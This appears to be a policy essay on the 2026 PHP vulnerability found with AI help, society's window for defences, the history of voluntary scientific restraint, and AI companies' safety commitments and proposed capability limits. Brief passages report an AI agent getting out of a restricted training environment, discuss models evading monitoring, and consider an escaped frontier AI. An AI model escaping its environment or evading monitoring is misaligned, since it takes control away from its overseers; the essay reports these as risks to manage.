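*PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, recounts that a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of the vulnerability in 2024. Nobody had shown how to attack it, the proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which was using AI to help audit PHP, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Researchers used several AI tools in the investigation, including Claude Mythos.

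The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security crisis* in Tom's Hardware. Since July, its security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

The team had planned to release the fix on 22 October, but details leaked when Calif accidentally published a video of the attack and another company released repaired software too early. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October. Nobody has explained how the attacker knew about them. The UK's cyber security agency advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not fix them immediately. The Wikimedia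 Foundation took many supporting services offline, and several European governments closed websites as a precaution.

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. The buffer for a given flaw can therefore end on the day the fix appears, even if open-weight models are still months behind the frontier. After that, safety depends on how quickly people install the fix.

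IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that used supported versions of PHP but did not show the fix on 22 October. Two days after the fix was released, it showed on 96% of sites whose hosting company installs updates for them, but on only 13% of sites on cloud servers whose owners install their own. After two weeks, the figure for cloud servers was 23%. Even if their owners had kept up that pace, they would have needed another month to reach half. These percentages are minimums, because some servers report the same version number after a fix is installed.

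The update rate was lower for older versions. Of the 265,141 sites on versions that PHP's developers no longer supported, 2.8% moved to a fixed version within two weeks. Some of the others may have installed a special patch that outsiders cannot detect.

The damage was much smaller than many people had feared. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In the most serious documented case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an attacker got into a US government-linked network through a firewall and then went after passwords.

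Slow patching did not lead to mass break-ins, probably because the attack was hard to carry out reliably on ordinary servers. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the chief executive of Trail of Bits, a security company, said the company had an exploit that worked on standard configurations but had not released it. If attackers had been as good as Trail of Bits at writing exploits, the unpatched servers might have mattered far more. This is some evidence that a lead in writing exploits protects people, although earlier break-ins may still come to light.

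### A deadline for society's defences

A year earlier, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had argued for using such delays. Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can track the frontier but cannot permanently control a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

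Yudkowsky made a similar comparison and concluded that Friendly AI had to come first. Toner concludes that society should use the buffer to prepare its defences, which need not involve AI. They include training for the companies that run essential services, plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, and stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic.

Let T_A be the date when society's defences against one particular capability are good enough. They are ready in time if

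T_A < T_F + L

where T_F + L is, as before, the date when the capability becomes widely available. T_A replaces T_S, since a power company can protect its network from hackers who use AI without anyone knowing how to give an AI good goals.

Each dangerous capability also has its own deadline. Toner suggests gaining time by delaying wide release and by forecasting capabilities. With three months' warning and a six-month lag, society has nine months to prepare. Delaying open release by another six months would make it fifteen. But if a new danger appeared every six months and each took two years to prepare for, society would have to work on four at once. Toner is pessimistic about our chances if several threats arrive together within a few years.

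Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had earlier urged governments and companies to pay more attention to adaptation, alongside efforts to change what AI can do. They define resilience as society's capacity to adapt. Their framework covers avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Repair matters in the PHP case because installing the fix keeps the next attacker out but does not help with passwords already stolen.

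In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They favor policies that would help in many possible futures over policies that try to keep AI scarce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also argues against trying to keep AI scarce, noting that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and even military confrontation.

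Project Glasswing fits Toner's version of this view well, since it delayed access and used the time to strengthen defences. The PHP figures suggest that T_A can be a long way off even when a free fix exists. IPinfo found that servers changed quickly when somebody else did the work, when a deadline was about to break something, or after an attack. Of the university web addresses it checked, 88% used a security certificate that Google's browser was about to reject, and only 9% still did a week later. Automatic updates and firm deadlines may therefore bring T_A closer and do more for resilience than more warnings would.

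The amount of work is also growing. In October and November 2026, the main US database of software flaws published more than 17,000 new entries a month, about four times the 2025 average.

### From software to biology and loss of control

Biological weapons pose the same problem, because a fixed capability gets cheaper over time. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough once capable models can run on private hardware. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

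Defenders have fewer advantages in biology, however. The owner of a program can use AI to search it for flaws and send the repair to every user at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. A lag of several months is long enough to fix a browser but may be far too short to vaccinate people. Preparations such as disease monitoring and faster vaccine production would have to begin well before the dangerous model exists.

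Attackers also face more obstacles in biology, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at these points, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. But far fewer failures are acceptable than in the PHP case, where a handful of successes among millions of attempts was a fairly good result, because a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

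The Mythos case is much less informative about loss of control. Toner explicitly excludes that danger from the argument for adaptation, since people have long dealt with criminals using new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Delaying release helps against misuse because the model is fairly safe while only careful people have it. If the model itself is the danger, the risk begins inside the company that built it, and there may be no buffer.

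Better-secured software would still make it harder for an AI to spread after escaping control. But Glasswing worked by giving defenders a stronger model than attackers had. Defenders facing an escaped frontier AI might have only weaker models.

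## The record of norms and voluntary restraint

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview although no law required it to. Scientists and companies have restrained themselves before, and their record is a rough test of whether norms can protect people from a developer that nothing else constrains. The table compares three of the best-known cases.

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | GPT-2 |
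|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint began | July 1974 | December 2015 | February 2019 |
| Who could have defected | Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory | A small team with access to a fertility clinic | Anyone with the skills and about $50,000 for compute |
| How people learned of breaches | Journalists reported breaches of the later rules | A journalist, then the scientist himself | The people responsible announced them |
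| Penalty | Loss of research grants | Dismissal and prison | None |
| How long restraint held | Seven months, until rules replaced it | Less than three years | Six months |

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other used genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

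No breach of the moratorium is known. Biologists gave up little by waiting, because the moratorium lasted only seven months and they had plenty of other experiments to do. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made precautions a condition of its grants.

Some researchers broke the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost some of his grants and resigned as head of his division. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979 as the dangers came to look smaller, so the strictest version did not have to last long.

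The Soviet Union was the important exception. Its scientists attended Asilomar while its government was setting up a secret programme to use the same techniques in biological weapons. The threat of losing an American research grant could not have stopped this programme, and Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

### Edited embryos

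Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. An international summit in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in patients before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway, to make them resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born that autumn.

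He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected, but none raised a public alarm. A journalist found the trial in a public registry in November 2018, and He then announced the births himself. His university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

The profession's disapproval came too late to prevent the births, and a state imposed the serious punishment. The response may have deterred others. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 met official opposition, and by the end of 2025 no other scientist was known to have produced a baby from an edited embryo. But interest in embryo editing continues, and in 2025 a US start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe.

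### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but published only its smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It later released larger versions in stages.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had built a copy of the full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had withheld. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that secrecy was pointless when the model was so easy to reproduce. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

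Persuasion worked on the first person who could have defected but failed on the next two. The damage was small because GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but the timing matches what the deadline model would predict for a cheap system.

### Breaches that nobody hears about

These three famous cases are a poor sample because people rarely write about experiments that scientists quietly decided against. Successful restraint is therefore probably more common than these cases suggest.

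The record also omits breaches that were never discovered. He Jiankui wanted recognition and the Brown graduates who replicated GPT-2 wanted to make a point, but the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years. Developers who intend harm have the most reason to hide. If outsiders learn of only one breach in four, a single known breach suggests about four in total.

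### Safety frameworks and how companies kept them

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This looks like the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, at least among large companies.

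Some companies have struggled to keep their voluntary safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, but xAI had only a draft by then. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety document for it, and explained that the release was experimental.

Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because the model might help novices make biological weapons. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level, including its warning signs, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had not published those warning signs. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

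The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, so public grading had not pushed every company in the same direction.

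The same index describes the collapse of a norm against military use of AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned such use of their models, and all four dropped their bans between 2024 and 2026. Each company that dropped its ban presumably made it less embarrassing for the next to do the same.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The original policy required more than safeguards. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes this commitment.

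Anthropic's promise to pause had already weakened. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

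Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory study was finished, stronger models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood favoured growth and competitiveness over safety.
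- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The think tank RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

These cases reflect the problem in the race models. In a remark to *TIME* quoted by Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger an expensive pause.

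Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's stronger safeguards if the cost was similar, publish regular reports on its overall risk, and set public but non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still warn that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

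Others were harsher. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to the harm existing chatbots cause.

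One defence is that nobody should have treated these policies as final. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. He later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and the company issued three further versions by the end of May. Frequent revision is a sensible way to improve a safety procedure but a poor way to reassure a rival, who needs to know that a promise will hold when it becomes hard to keep.

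### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included two Nobel laureates, as well as people who want AI to advance faster. The critics also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and said the company had tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York.

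Despite the statement, investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company's prospectus described AI that helps build its successor, which the critics called reckless, as a possible competitive advantage.

### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company make outsiders more likely to notice if it breaks a promise, so the company has less to gain from breaking one.

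In September 2026, Anthropic announced a plan in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk teams. In October it said that six METR staff had begun working under these terms, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. This is the clearest recent example of a safety practice spreading from one leading company to another.

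On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so companies may choose an undemanding one.

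Access also has limits. Anthropic cut material from METR's study of Anthropic's progress, though METR had the right to disclose the cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know where material is missing, but they cannot check it themselves.

### A common limit on capability

In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. He suggested that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than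 surrender humanity's control over its future.

The proposal would tie the frontier's progress to safety research, so that T_F could not arrive until part of T_S had. It is still only an outline, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI wants shared rules for much the same reason that Anthropic dropped its promise, which is that a company should not fall behind because it is careful.

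Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a bad limit. The table gives some of his figures, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

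| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Much of o1's and o3's ability comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and does not change this measure.

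凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, sets out Kaplan's other two objections. A company could avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

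Unlike a limit on compute, a limit based on loss would also reflect more efficient methods. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a compute limit set at that level would have missed them. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. This combination would be harder to cheat but also harder to agree on.

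The exchange of figures between OpenAI and Anthropic was immediately useful. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where the company stood. Anthropic responded with its own figures within about two weeks. Neither company has yet accepted a limit.

### Did pressure change what companies do?

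In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies then became much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce, but Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and the story makes Anthropic look good. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits mention safety mainly to fit in. He also objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

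Voluntary policies have changed some conduct. Anthropic's policy led it to build filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies introduced similar filters. These cost relatively little and did not require any company to give up a lead.

Two recent decisions required greater sacrifices. In September, after an AI agent got out of a restricted training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the aim was to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

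Outsiders cannot confirm Anthropic's delay, since nobody else saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that some delay occurred, because Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The November statement came later, so it cannot have caused the delay. Earlier criticism might have contributed. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

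UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's products appeared on schedule. If the leading company pauses for d months while the next is g months behind, the frontier is delayed by d or g months, whichever is smaller. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so after a few months, a pause by one of them would delay the frontier no further.

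Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. No company or country has a lead that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he too now wants Congress to require evaluators and speed limits.

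Reputation has therefore worked best at getting companies to disclose information and adopt safeguards that burden them little. Companies have also accepted short delays, on terms they set themselves. Anthropic changed a promise when it threatened the company's place in the race.

### Developers who publish their weights

In the deadline model, the danger comes mainly from people who can download a dangerous AI model, so it matters most whether the companies that publish weights would withhold one. There is some evidence of caution. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August.

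Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark private and Alibaba's to withhold some Qwen models are harder to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in 2024 that publishing weights did not hurt the company's revenue because it did not sell access to its models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. But a company that hopes to earn money from its best model has a reason to withhold it even without safety concerns. If safety were the main reason, one would expect the company to name the dangerous ability, publish its tests and keep later models private for as long as the danger lasted.

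Moonshot's conduct suggests that there is not yet a strong norm against publishing. It published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, even though government testers had found that Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a weak network. That ability may not be dangerous enough to justify secrecy, since closed models were better at it, but Moonshot has not shown what would keep it from publishing a model.

Many of these developers also follow a rival norm, that openness is the responsible choice. After Mistral failed the safety index, it told Axios that the grading penalised open-source work (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that its customers can add the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also risky. A developer that believes this gains respect from its peers by publishing, so concern for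 its reputation can make it less willing to withhold its work.

Restraint by the leaders can still slow these companies down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If US companies kept new models private for six more months, their followers would have no new models to imitate during that time. This would delay T_D even if the followers did not care about the norm, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

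Norms have little direct influence on those people. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model may have no customers, investors or colleagues to disappoint, and with thousands of such people, even a very reliable norm would fail to stop someone. A norm can protect against them only by influencing the few companies that supply the weights, and most of those companies have not joined the recent American efforts. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord. Amazon, which made the best American open-weight model, did not sign it either, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.
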